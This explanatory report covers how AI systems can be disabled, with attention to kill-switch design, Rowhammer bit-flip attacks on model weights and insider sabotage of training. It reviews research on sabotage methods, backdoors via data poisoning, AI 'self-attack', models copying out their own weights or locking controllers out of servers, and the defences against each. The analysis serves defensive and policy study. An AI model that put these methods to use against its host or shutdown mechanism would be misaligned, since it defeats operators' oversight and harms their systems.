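# Disabling an AI system by attacking its core program, and protecting the means of shutdown

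## What an AI system's core program is and how it can be disabled

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program running on expensive but otherwise ordinary hardware. It works only while the files it needs are intact and the machines it runs on have power. Its core program is the part it cannot run without, which consists of the weights (the learned numbers that hold the model's abilities), the code that runs them, and the configuration that code needs. Disabling a system means making it unable to do its work, by any means and for any reason. A criminal who scrambles the weight files disables it, and so does an engineer who cuts the servers' power in an emergency. A shutdown is a disabling ordered by someone with the authority to do so. A shutdown mechanism is the technical means of carrying out a shutdown, and newspapers and legislators usually call it a kill switch.

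### One request, from keyboard to answer

When a customer asks a hosted chatbot to summarise a contract, the text goes to the developer's serving software, which checks the customer's credentials (a password, or an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the customer's own program) and passes the job to a server with room for it. There, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, fragments of words that each have a number in a fixed list. Three words make about four tokens, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The code for inference, which means running a trained model, then puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The code picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is finished.

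The weights are stored on disk as files, which RAND estimates take up terabytes for the largest models. To run the model, the servers must copy the weights into the memory of their AI chips, and a model of that size needs many chips at once. A small configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, and without it the inference code cannot arrange the weights correctly. The tokenizer is equally small and necessary. If its list of tokens is shifted by one entry, the model receives nonsense even though every weight is correct.

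An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. It also has a harness, a program that passes the model's output to its tools and returns the results. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when the first one becomes unavailable. So disabling one core program may leave the agent running on a different one.

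How hard each part is to disable depends a good deal on how many copies of it exist. A busy service keeps many copies of the weights in memory, one for each group of chips that answers requests, and the inference code, configuration and tokenizer are on every server. Stored weights normally have a master copy and some backups. The administrator account that controls the servers, the release process that sends them new files, and a data centre's connection to the grid may each exist only once. The layout varies between companies, but these single items matter most to an attacker because a fault in the release process, for example, reaches every copy it updates.

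RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" of a model among the routes open to a thief, but those copies are also the main protection against someone who wants to destroy the model. They make shutdown harder for the owner, who may have to find every copy. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, copy and change its weights, the owner has no hope of finding them all.

A developer that lost every copy of a model's weights could train the model again if it kept the know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, distinguishes this know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, from weights, a discrete file that gives whoever holds it a working model at once. RAND's 2024 report puts the training cost of GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and that of Google's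 Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, which gives a rough floor for the cost of replacing a large model.

### Stopped, degraded, destroyed or altered

Security engineers classify harm to computer systems as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this scheme to AI. Confidentiality means that weights and data stay secret. Integrity means that nobody has changed the weights, the training data or the infrastructure without permission. Availability means that the system works when its authorised users need it. Both RAND reports deal almost entirely with confidentiality, so the best-known guidance on protecting weights is about preventing theft, and readers interested in sabotage have to adapt it.

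Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives already protect availability, because providers lose revenue in every outage. That seems right for failed disks and surges in customer demand, but less convincing for attacks by a determined state. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

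Loss of integrity or availability can leave a system in four conditions, and the way back is different for each.

A stopped system's core program is intact but not running. Someone has cut off its power, network access or credentials, and the system runs again once these are restored. Because stopping is reversible, it is the least destructive way for a legitimate owner to disable a system, and the least satisfying for an enemy.

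A degraded system still answers, but badly or slowly. Banerjee and Aarne call deliberate degradation "model sabotage", which includes making a model less intelligent, less able to act by itself, or wasteful of computing power. They expect operators to catch it fairly easily, because performance monitoring and standard tests show the decline. If the damage is only in memory, as with memory faults, reloading clean files fixes it.

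An AI system is destroyed when its owner has no usable copy of its core program left. Deleting the program destroys the system if the backups are deleted too. Encrypting the files, as extortionists do, stops the system without destroying it if the owner has the key or a clean backup. Otherwise, the weights are lost.

An altered system can appear to run normally while doing something its owner did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne call this subversion. The forms they describe range from political bias, to backdoors activated by a trigger phrase, to secret loyalties, where a model schemes for an attacker without any trigger. They concede that current models lack the awareness and agency for secret loyalties, but backdoors are already possible. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million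 to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Subversion can also disable a system indirectly, because an owner who discovers it can no longer trust the model and will probably have to switch it off, along with whatever depends on it.

### Checking that a file is the right file

A cryptographic hash can help show whether a core program has been altered. It is a short number calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in a terabyte of weights gives a completely different one. With a modern hash, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. An operator who recorded the hash when the model was finished can recompute it a year later to check for changes. The check is unreliable if an intruder could also overwrite the recorded hash.

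A digital signature closes that gap. The developer has two linked keys, and it keeps one private and shares the other publicly. It computes a signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder who changes the weights cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. Chips can use the same method for attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running.

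These tools make a file tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected, but they do not make it hard to change. An intruder with write access can still corrupt a signed file. The loading software will then reject the file, so the system stops instead of running an altered version. That is usually the better outcome, but it also gives an attacker who only wanted to shut the system down what they wanted. Signatures also miss some attacks. A developer who does not know that an attacker has poisoned the training data will sign the poisoned model, and a check at loading does not detect later changes to the weights in memory.

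### Who might do it, and where they start

A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what access they have and what they want. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of that report by Irregular, a security company that worked on it, describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state operations. When the goal is to disable a system, the access an attacker starts with matters as much as their resources.

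- An outsider starts with what any customer has, a public website and an API, and must get further through unpatched software, stolen passwords or a deceived employee. As of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft, although leading AI companies had suffered other breaches.
- An insider starts with a working account and some knowledge of where the copies are. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the models that developers run internally as high-value targets for theft or sabotage.
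- A supplier starts with a trusted way in. The company installs the supplier's update, library or chip itself, and may have no reason to look inside.
- A state can recruit or impersonate any of these, and it can also use force: RAND's list includes armed break-in and military takeover. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should do, a national policy to deter theft or sabotage by states came first for importance.
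- The AI system itself starts inside, on the servers, perhaps with credentials and permission to write code. Gekker and colleagues use the term self-attack for an AI system acting against the infrastructure that hosts it. Their experts put threat modelling for self-attacks fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing of this general kind, and they disclose the connection.

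The AI system itself has no obvious reason to damage its core program. It is more likely to target the shutdown mechanism or a successor. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* mentions models that might copy out their own weights or sabotage the training of the next generation.

For any human adversary, sabotage is easier than theft in one respect, because it does not require moving data out of the building. A thief has to move terabytes, and RAND counts the size of the files as a help to defenders, who can watch for the traffic. Sabotage may only require overwriting a small part of one file, which limits on outgoing data do not prevent.

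### Where an authorised person can intervene

Someone with good reasons to shut a system down has to consider the same parts as an attacker. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes these parts to policymakers. It starts from the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and describes an AI kill switch by its level, owner and action.

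Intervention levels range from the hardware and physical infrastructure up to the software and communications that let an AI system act in the digital world. Each level has an intervention owner, the party with technical control of the switch, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI. Interventions at every level can be narrow or broad, and broader ones cause more collateral damage. A network intervention can temporarily block a single address or cut the connections between many, while an infrastructure intervention can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

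The right combination of measures depends on the incident. Against a malicious customer of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the customer's address, API access or harness, or disconnecting chips. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may need several broader measures and more people to coordinate them. Before giving any order, officials have to know where the incident originates, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls it and how to contact them, and how to verify that it worked. Mapping the levels and their owners is more useful than imagining a single off switch, but it leaves a lot to establish in an emergency, and an attacker could use the same map to choose a target.

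### Why protecting a system and stopping it conflict

An adversary can disable an AI system by abusing any mechanism that lets an authorised person stop it, but measures that protect the system from sabotage can also hinder a lawful stop. Most of the disagreement about kill switches comes from people who worry about one of these risks more than the other.

Redesigning the stop signal does not easily remove the conflict. If a system runs until an "off" message arrives, anyone can keep it running by blocking the message. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI chips that work only while they keep receiving fresh licences, made with a key that the authorising body holds. It chooses this design because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California,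 Berkeley describes to Hall a similar design, in which a message must arrive every minute or the system does not operate. Such designs are fail-safe, meaning that the system goes to a safe state, here off, when a part fails or a signal is lost. But anyone who can interrupt the licences can then turn the system off, and if the authorising body loses its key, every chip stops.

Shutting down an AI system may be unsafe when other services depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that triggering a switch too readily would cause disruption and economic harm. Switches built into chips could give hackers "a juicy target" and let regimes close down projects they dislike, according to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill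 Switches” For AI*, expects users in the United States and abroad to fear that the U.S. government could unilaterally turn off their computing. These are predictions about mechanisms that Nitzberg calls more an aspiration than a reality. They identify ways the switches could be abused, but not how likely abuse is.

Data centres have backup power so that a grid failure does not interrupt service to their customers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which this power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, so cutting the grid link would not have shut them down. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that an AI system's work is spread over many sites, so there is no single place to shut it off. Michael Vermeer of RAND tells Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial, but that companies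 have little reason to use one when stopping would lose them business.

Access control can protect the means of shutdown, but it can also block their use. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), lawyers and technologists opposed to a mandatory switch imagine a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. They treat this as science fiction, but the scenario doesn't require the password system to fail, since a system working as designed would shut out anyone without the new passwords. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes the usual remedy, which is to keep the stop on a separate control plane outside the model, where staff can revoke the agent's credentials. That helps as long as the agent cannot obtain credentials for the control plane, and IT Brew's *Why an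 AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* questions whether an agent able to escape other limits would leave this one alone.

Engineering also cannot settle who should be authorised to shut a system down. IT Brew asks whether this should be the vendor or the customer's head of IT when AI is embedded in business software. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified, even as lawmakers propose to back it with legal orders.

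Cases of disabling, hostile or lawful, differ so much in their details that it helps to put the same four questions to each:

1. Who wants the system off? The same deleted file may be a crime or the execution of an order, and a defence has to admit one party while it excludes the other.
2. What must they reach? It may be a few bits in memory, the master copy of the weights, a signing key, a power line, or a person with the right password.
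3. What survives? Backups, copies in other hands and the developers' own know-how decide whether the system is gone for a minute or for good.
4. Which defence helps, and does it also stand in the way of a legitimate shutdown?

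## Bit flips in the weights of a running model

An attacker who cannot reach the stored weight files may be able to change the copy that a server has loaded into memory. Researchers usually assume that the attacker is another customer of the same cloud company who has no special permissions and runs a program on the same machine as the model. The program can sometimes change single bits in neighboring memory by reading its own memory in a particular pattern. A model with 14 billion 16-bit weights has more than 200 billion bits, and in some experiments changing one of them was enough to stop it working. Researchers produced all of these results using their own or rented hardware, or copies of open-weight models.

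### Rowhammer

Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row of cells many times a second, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the graphics memory discussed below. Opening a row to read it slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. A single read is harmless, but if a program opens the same row thousands of times before the next refresh, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. This effect is called Rowhammer, and Kim and colleagues demonstrated it systematically in 2014.

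Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, found that the weakest cell in a graphics card's memory flipped after about 12,300 openings within one refresh period. In earlier measurements they cite, newer memory was easier to disturb, with flips after 139,000 openings in DDR3, an older generation of ordinary computer memory, and about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4.

Memory manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. The chip can track only a few rows at once in each bank, or block of rows (16 on the card in *GPUHammer*), so attackers get round this defence by also opening many decoy rows.

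The attacker has little choice about which bits flip, because weak cells are in fixed places and each one normally flips in only one direction. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) accounts for this by checking each bit it would change against a map of the flips possible in the victim's memory, and skipping any bit without a match. The attacker also needs the target bit to be stored in a weak cell close to rows the attacker controls. A flip that ruins a model in a simulation may therefore be impossible on a particular machine.

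### Why one bit can matter

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For ordinary values, the number is ±1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127), with the fraction in binary. The weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2^−1, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110. Flipping the first of those eight bits gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^127, or about 2.55 × 10^38. When the model multiplies by this weight, the result is far larger than what the other weights contribute. The same flip in a weight of 1.5 fills the exponent with ones, which is the code for "not a number", and the error spreads to every later calculation that uses the result. Flipping the last fraction bit changes either weight by roughly a ten-millionth.

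Many operators store weights as small integers to save memory, which also limits the damage a bit flip can do. An 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127. The number 3 is 00000011, and because the first bit counts for −128, flipping it gives −125, which is a large change but still within that range. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that attacks on 8-bit weights typically need more flips for this reason.

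Some weights also matter far more than others. Yu and colleagues used the term "super weight" for a single parameter whose removal can stop a language model from producing sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), a later study of whether these parameters can be trained on their own, locates them in the down-projection, the last matrix in a layer's feed-forward part. Removing a weight here means setting it to zero in software, so the finding is not evidence about Rowhammer, but it suggests that even a model with billions of weights can depend on a single one.

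### Finding the bits that matter

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed how much the choice of bits matters. Their best-known target was ResNet-18, an image classifier whose 8-bit weights total about 93 million bits. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, while flipping 13 well-chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing at random among the test's 1,000 categories.

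Their search relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and on its gradient, which estimates how much the loss would change if a given bit changed. Developers use gradients in training to lower the loss, and the attack uses them to raise it:

1. Run a small sample of images through the model and calculate the gradient for every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, record the loss, and put the bit back.
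3. Compare the layers, and permanently flip the bit that raised the loss most.
4. Start again with the damaged model, because the best second flip depends on the first.

Random flips do little damage because most hit either low-order bits, which barely change a weight, or weights that barely affect the loss. This is much truer of integer weights than of floating-point ones. Rakin and colleagues report that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen floating-point weight broke ResNet-18. The results of their search also depended on the sample images. One small network needed 8 flips in one trial and 31 in another. The researchers simulated these flips in software.

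Later work applied similar searches to language models. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that an attack called GenBFA reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, Meta's open-weight model, from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips.

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips needed to one. They tested seven open-weight models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and scored weights by multiplying the gradient by the largest change that a flip could make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. This limit avoids "not a number" crashes and hides the flip from a check for abnormal values. They skipped weights that could not rank in the top 100, which cut the number of scores needed for Qwen3-14B from 14.8 billion to 15,569. They then tried the candidates one by one. With 16-bit weights, a single flip in each model was enough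 to reduce its score to 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Qwen3-14B had scored 77% before the flip. Llama 3.1 8B had 52 different bits that could each push its score below the level of guessing. When the researchers could attack only the 8-bit weights, the hardest model to attack, Gemma 3 12B, needed five flips on the same test.

These figures are the best of three runs, each scored on 100 examples, and the flips were again made in software. Guessing on four-option questions gives 25%, so the damaged models that scored 0% were probably no longer producing recognisable answers. The change to the weight is hard to see, but *TFL*, by the same researchers, describes the output after SBFA or GenBFA as nonsensical and easy for users to notice. The researchers also cite some evidence of robustness from an earlier study, which flipped only the sign bits of floating-point weights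 and found no obvious loss of performance.

A more careful attacker can leave the model working and change only some of its answers. TFL used fewer than 50 bit flips to make models give chosen wrong answers to selected questions, with little effect on other answers. It also cites PrisonBreak, which removed models' safety restrictions with fewer than 25 flips. Both attacks produce altered systems in the sense used earlier.

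Most of these searches assume that the attacker has the victim's exact weights, which is realistic if the victim runs an open-weight model. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the attacker knows the architecture. The attacker studies a public model of the same design and picks the layer that most changes the spread of the numbers passing through it. Within that layer, the search favours large weights that receive large inputs. The paper reports that the same positions remain vulnerable after fine-tuning, so a hospital that had privately adapted a public model would still be exposed. The method helps much less against a company that keeps both its weights and its architecture secret.

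### Making a model run too long

Two recent attacks are designed to make a model more expensive to run, rather than less accurate. A language model finishes an answer by producing an end-of-sequence token. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) flip bits only in the row of weights that calculates this token's score. Making the token less likely doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other tokens, so the text can remain fluent while the model fails to stop. The attack needed between one and four flips on the ten models tested, which had 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. On Llama 3 8B, one flip made every test prompt run to the maximum length.

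A customer can already send prompts designed to produce very long answers, but that customer pays for the extra text. After a bit flip in the weights, everyone who uses that copy of the model gets long answers, and either they or the provider pays for the extra text. This degrades the service rather than stopping it, although long answers can also use up capacity that other customers need.

In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, known as experts. They found that some experts are active mainly when the model is about to stop. Switching off an average of fewer than four of these experts increased output by an average of 5,912% across four models. They then searched for bits in the router that would have the same effect when flipped, and tested flips on four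 models.

The 5,912% figure comes from switching off experts directly, which the researchers treat as an upper bound on what bit flips could do. They count an answer as infinite generation when it reaches their limit of 1,024 tokens. Under that limit, an answer can only grow sixtyfold if it was originally about 17 tokens or shorter, so the percentage depends heavily on tasks with very short answers. The limit also suggests a simple defence, since an operator can cap the length of answers. The cap would not fix the model, but it would limit the cost of each request.

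Both attacks assume that the attacker shares hardware with the victim and knows the weights of the victim's model. The *Groundhog* experiments ran on Nvidia A100 chips, and GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100 it tested. The *Groundhog* results are therefore evidence that the models are fragile, but much weaker evidence that someone could attack them this way on those chips.

### Flips on real hardware

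The record of physical attacks is shorter. Karamat and colleagues report that *DeepHammer*, which used Rowhammer on computer memory, compromised 11 neural network designs with 2 to 24 bit flips. They also describe LLWRA, an attack on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. LLWRA combines Rowhammer with a search for influential blocks of 128 weights, which it replaces with other blocks. The attack reduced GPT-2's accuracy on a text benchmark from 78% to below 5%.

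*GPUHammer* was the first demonstration on a separate graphics card, the kind of hardware on which most AI models run. The card was an Nvidia A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar hammered four memory banks and found eight flips in total. Their attack on a model requires several things:

- The attacker and the victim take turns on the same card, with their data in the same memory bank.
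- The memory manager gives memory that the attacker has just released straight to the victim, which lets the attacker place the victim's weights over a known weak cell.
- Error-correcting memory, explained below, is off. This is the default on such cards.

They then attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, using four of the flips. Two of them landed on the top exponent bit, and average accuracy fell from about 71% to below 0.1%. The other two landed in the fraction and had almost no effect. The researchers moved the victim's memory by a random distance up to 50 times per model, without searching for important weights, and reported the worst result. This took about half an hour per model. For one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average. An attacker could therefore do this without knowing the weights, so keeping them secret is a poor defence for models in floating-point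 formats. However, none of the flips lined up with the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, and the classifiers are far smaller than current language models.

In the preprint *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim a physical attack on a more modern language model. They report flipping a chosen bit in as little as 31.7 seconds and reducing a model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. The claim needs independent confirmation. They give an attack frequency of 464.3 times per second, and if this counts row openings, it is hundreds of times too slow by the measurements in *GPUHammer*. They call the attack remote, but the attacker must be able to run a program on the victim's machine. There is thus little physical evidence on language models, and the most alarming numbers come from simulations.

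### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. The common version corrects one wrong bit in a small block and detects two, but can fail when three are wrong. On the A6000, each block is 16 bytes. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar concluded that ECC would stop their attack, but would use 6.5% of the card's memory and slow AI workloads by 3–10%. Nvidia recommended turning ECC on.

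A year later, members of the same group found a way past it. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the important rows harder than the decoys and produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of Nvidia card with ECC off. The best earlier attack had produced 758. At the new rate, some blocks contain two or three flips at once.

With ECC on, they recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of an A6000. The silent corruption was a triple flip that the card logged as a corrected error. An uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. They could cause about one uncorrectable error an hour, and estimate that the repeated resets would take a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported itself as defective.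 ECC is still worth having because unnoticed wrong answers are usually worse than a crash, though an attacker may only want to cause a crash.

The most serious result in *GPUThor* was a takeover of the host computer. With ECC on, and after about four days of preparation, the researchers flipped bits in the card's address tables and gained full administrator rights. *GPUThor* did not attack model weights, but an attacker with administrator rights does not need to find a fragile weight, because they can delete or overwrite every file that the machine is allowed to change.

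The same attack produced no flips on the other cards tested, which included newer workstation cards and the A30, a data-centre card with high-bandwidth memory. The largest AI services mostly use chips with this kind of memory. Nvidia's server chips from the A100 onwards can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so another user's program on the same chip need not crash.

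Treating these chips as immune would be rash. *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which an older type of high-bandwidth memory flipped after about 20,000 openings. Attacks on ordinary memory have also improved. According to *TFL*, the first successful attack on the DDR5 generation worked on one of ten modules, and a later one produced flips reliably. Still, nobody in these studies has flipped a bit on the chips that run the largest services by running a program on them.

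### Keeping neighbours away and checking the weights

An operator can prevent this attack, whatever the hammering pattern, by not sharing the card, because Rowhammer needs the attacker's data to be close to the victim's. *GPUHammer* says that two Nvidia features also keep different users' data out of the same memory bank: one divides a card's memory between users, and the other assigns whole cards to a protected virtual machine. A developer that fills its own servers with its own model doesn't share them with other customers, but other code on those machines is still a risk, including programs that an AI agent writes and runs there.

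If separation fails, the operator has to detect the damage. A hash check at loading runs before these flips happen, so the operator needs a runtime checksum, which makes the same kind of comparison on the weights in memory while the model runs. A checksum over all the weights will catch any single flip, but the server needs time to read them, and customers may receive bad answers between checks.

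Methods that take less computation also check less. Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, which runs a fixed test input through a model and compares the result with a stored one. It can miss flips that have little effect on that input, and an attacker who knows the input can look for such flips. A test question every minute would probably be enough to detect the gibberish that *SBFA* produces. A *TFL* attack changes only a few selected answers, so detecting it requires a checksum over all the weights.

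Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected memory errors, which may reveal hammering before it corrupts any weights. However, Lin, Qu and colleagues found that the error counter on their cards became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Repairing or reloading the model

*BitFlipScope* is a method for finding and repairing damage from bit flips without retraining. If a clean copy of the model exists, the method feeds the same input to the clean and damaged copies and finds the layer where their internal numbers start to differ. It then uses hashes to compare a small part of the weights and restores any that have changed.

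Without a clean copy, it can only narrow the fault down to a block, one of the repeating units that make up the model. It strengthens and weakens each block's contribution in turn, by up to 40%, and measures how much the loss changes. Adjusting a damaged block changes the loss much more than adjusting a healthy one. The operator can then reduce the damaged block's influence, but the wrong bit remains and the model loses some of what that block did.

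Reloading the whole model from a clean file is simpler. Karamat and colleagues object that large models take time to move across networks and storage, that the saved copy may be in many pieces, and that it may be corrupt. They also say that most real deployments have no clean copy available. That may be true of a small device in the field, but it seems unlikely for a company that sells access to its own model, which needs stored copies to start new servers. For such a company, the first two problems would slow recovery but not prevent it.

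Restarting the program may load the damaged weights again, even when the file on disk is fine. Operating systems often keep recently read files in memory to save time, and *BitHydra* describes earlier attacks that corrupt this temporary copy. The operator has to clear the temporary copy or reboot, then check the hash of the loaded weights. Reloading also leaves the attacker in place, so the operator should move the model to another machine or remove the neighbour.

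### One server or the whole service

On current evidence, bit flips can temporarily disable one server's copy of a model, but not a large hosted service. To disable the service, an attacker would need to run a program alongside every copy of the weights in the service's memory, on hardware vulnerable to bit flips, and do the damage faster than the operator could reload the weights. Knowing which bit to flip barely helps with any of these requirements. The stored weights survive, so any outage is likely to last minutes or hours.

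Smaller operators are more exposed. A company that runs one copy of an open-weight model on a rented A6000, shares the card with strangers and leaves ECC off meets nearly all the conditions for the attack in *GPUHammer*. Corrupting that copy could take down the company's whole service until somebody notices and restarts the model.

A reliable attack on current high-bandwidth memory would change this judgement, especially where several customers share a chip. So would the takeover of a machine that holds credentials for the storage or release systems. *GPUThor* has already demonstrated a takeover. With those credentials, the attacker could move from one copy of the model to the files that supply every copy, much as an insider could.

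Bit flips have no sensible use as a shutdown mechanism, because an owner can reliably stop the same server by ending the program or cutting the power. ECC, separate hardware and checksums protect against bit flips without interfering with either method. But software that automatically reloads a model when a check fails may also restart one that its owner has deliberately stopped, so a shutdown order has to cover the recovery software too.

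## Sabotage of stored models and training code by an insider

An employee with permission to edit a company's model files or training code does not need Rowhammer to damage a model. Damage to a stored file survives a restart, and the release process may copy it to every server. The employee can also sabotage a model during training. The best-known case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

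### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 and confirmed the dismissal on 19 October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model* quotes the company's statement that he "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* reports that the project belonged to the commercial technology team, which works on advertising. ByteDance denied that the interference affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

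According to the rumours, the interference affected more than 8,000 AI chips and caused losses above $10 million. ByteDance called the rumours seriously exaggerated but gave no figure of its own, according to Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, still stated the disputed number as fact in its headline.

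The company then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, a postgraduate at Peking University. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that it asked a Beijing court for a public apology, 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and another 20,000 yuan for expenses. A company memo alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore* describes the alleged target as infrastructure for training large language models, which seems to conflict with ByteDance's earlier statement.

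The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg reported on a ruling it had seen. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all his wages, according to a summary of Bloomberg's report in 凤凰网's *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026). Tian told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He admitted that this was wrong and called it a vigilante act. ByteDance did not comment on his dismissal, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*.

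These accounts describe different kinds of damage. If Tian only ended a program, its owner could restart it and would lose some computing time. If he altered the training code, as ByteDance alleged, the team would also have to work out which results it could still trust. A ruling for breach of contract is compatible with either account.

The sums in the lawsuit are weak evidence of the scale of the damage. ByteDance claimed about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million loss, and the court awarded a sixteenth of what it claimed. This doesn't disprove the rumour, because a company suing a student may not expect to recover its full losses, but no public evidence supports it.

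The motive was apparently a quarrel over computing power, and neither account involves a spy or an extortionist. Computing power is scarce in most AI research teams, so a company that watches only for foreign agents and thieves could miss the next case. It also can't rely much on the threat of dismissal, since by October 2026 Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a new AI company that his investors valued at $200 million.

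### Why sabotage can look like a bug

Training code repeatedly feeds a model a batch of data, measures its error and adjusts the weights slightly. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else it needs to resume from that point. Large training runs often fail without sabotage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. An insider who stopped a job once a week would have added only about eight interruptions over the same period.

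A fault that lets a training run finish with a slightly worse model is harder to notice than a crash. It can come from a badly chosen setting, a mistake in how the code shuffles the data, or a small error in one calculation. Programmers make all of these mistakes by accident too. In a research project, nobody knows in advance how good the result should be, so the team may conclude that its idea was poor and drop it without looking for a fault.

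Randomness makes the comparison even harder. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs of the same clean code give slightly different scores. Suppose that these scores have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, and that sabotage lowers the average score by half a point. With *n* runs of the suspect code and *n* of a clean version, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.5 × √(2/*n*). Eight runs of each version reduce this error to a quarter of a point, half the size of the effect. A team can afford sixteen runs of a small model, but not of one that costs tens of millions of dollars to train.

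Finding the faulty line of code may not show whether it was sabotage, because a programmer could write the same line by mistake. Better evidence comes from records of who made the change, whether a colleague reviewed it, and whether the fault appears only in jobs run by people other than the suspect. These records are useful only if the suspect could not edit them.

The best defences are ordinary software practices. A second person reviews each change, jobs run from a fixed copy of the reviewed code, and permissions stop one researcher from ending or editing another's work. Such permissions would normally have prevented what Tian says he did. Research teams often relax these practices because they slow down experiments.

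To recover, the team has to go back to a checkpoint saved before the interference. If someone altered the code three weeks before the team noticed, every checkpoint from those three weeks is suspect, and the team has to repeat the work. A team that deletes old checkpoints to save space may have no clean one left.

### Altering, replacing and deleting files

Once a model is finished, an insider can alter its files, replace them or delete them.

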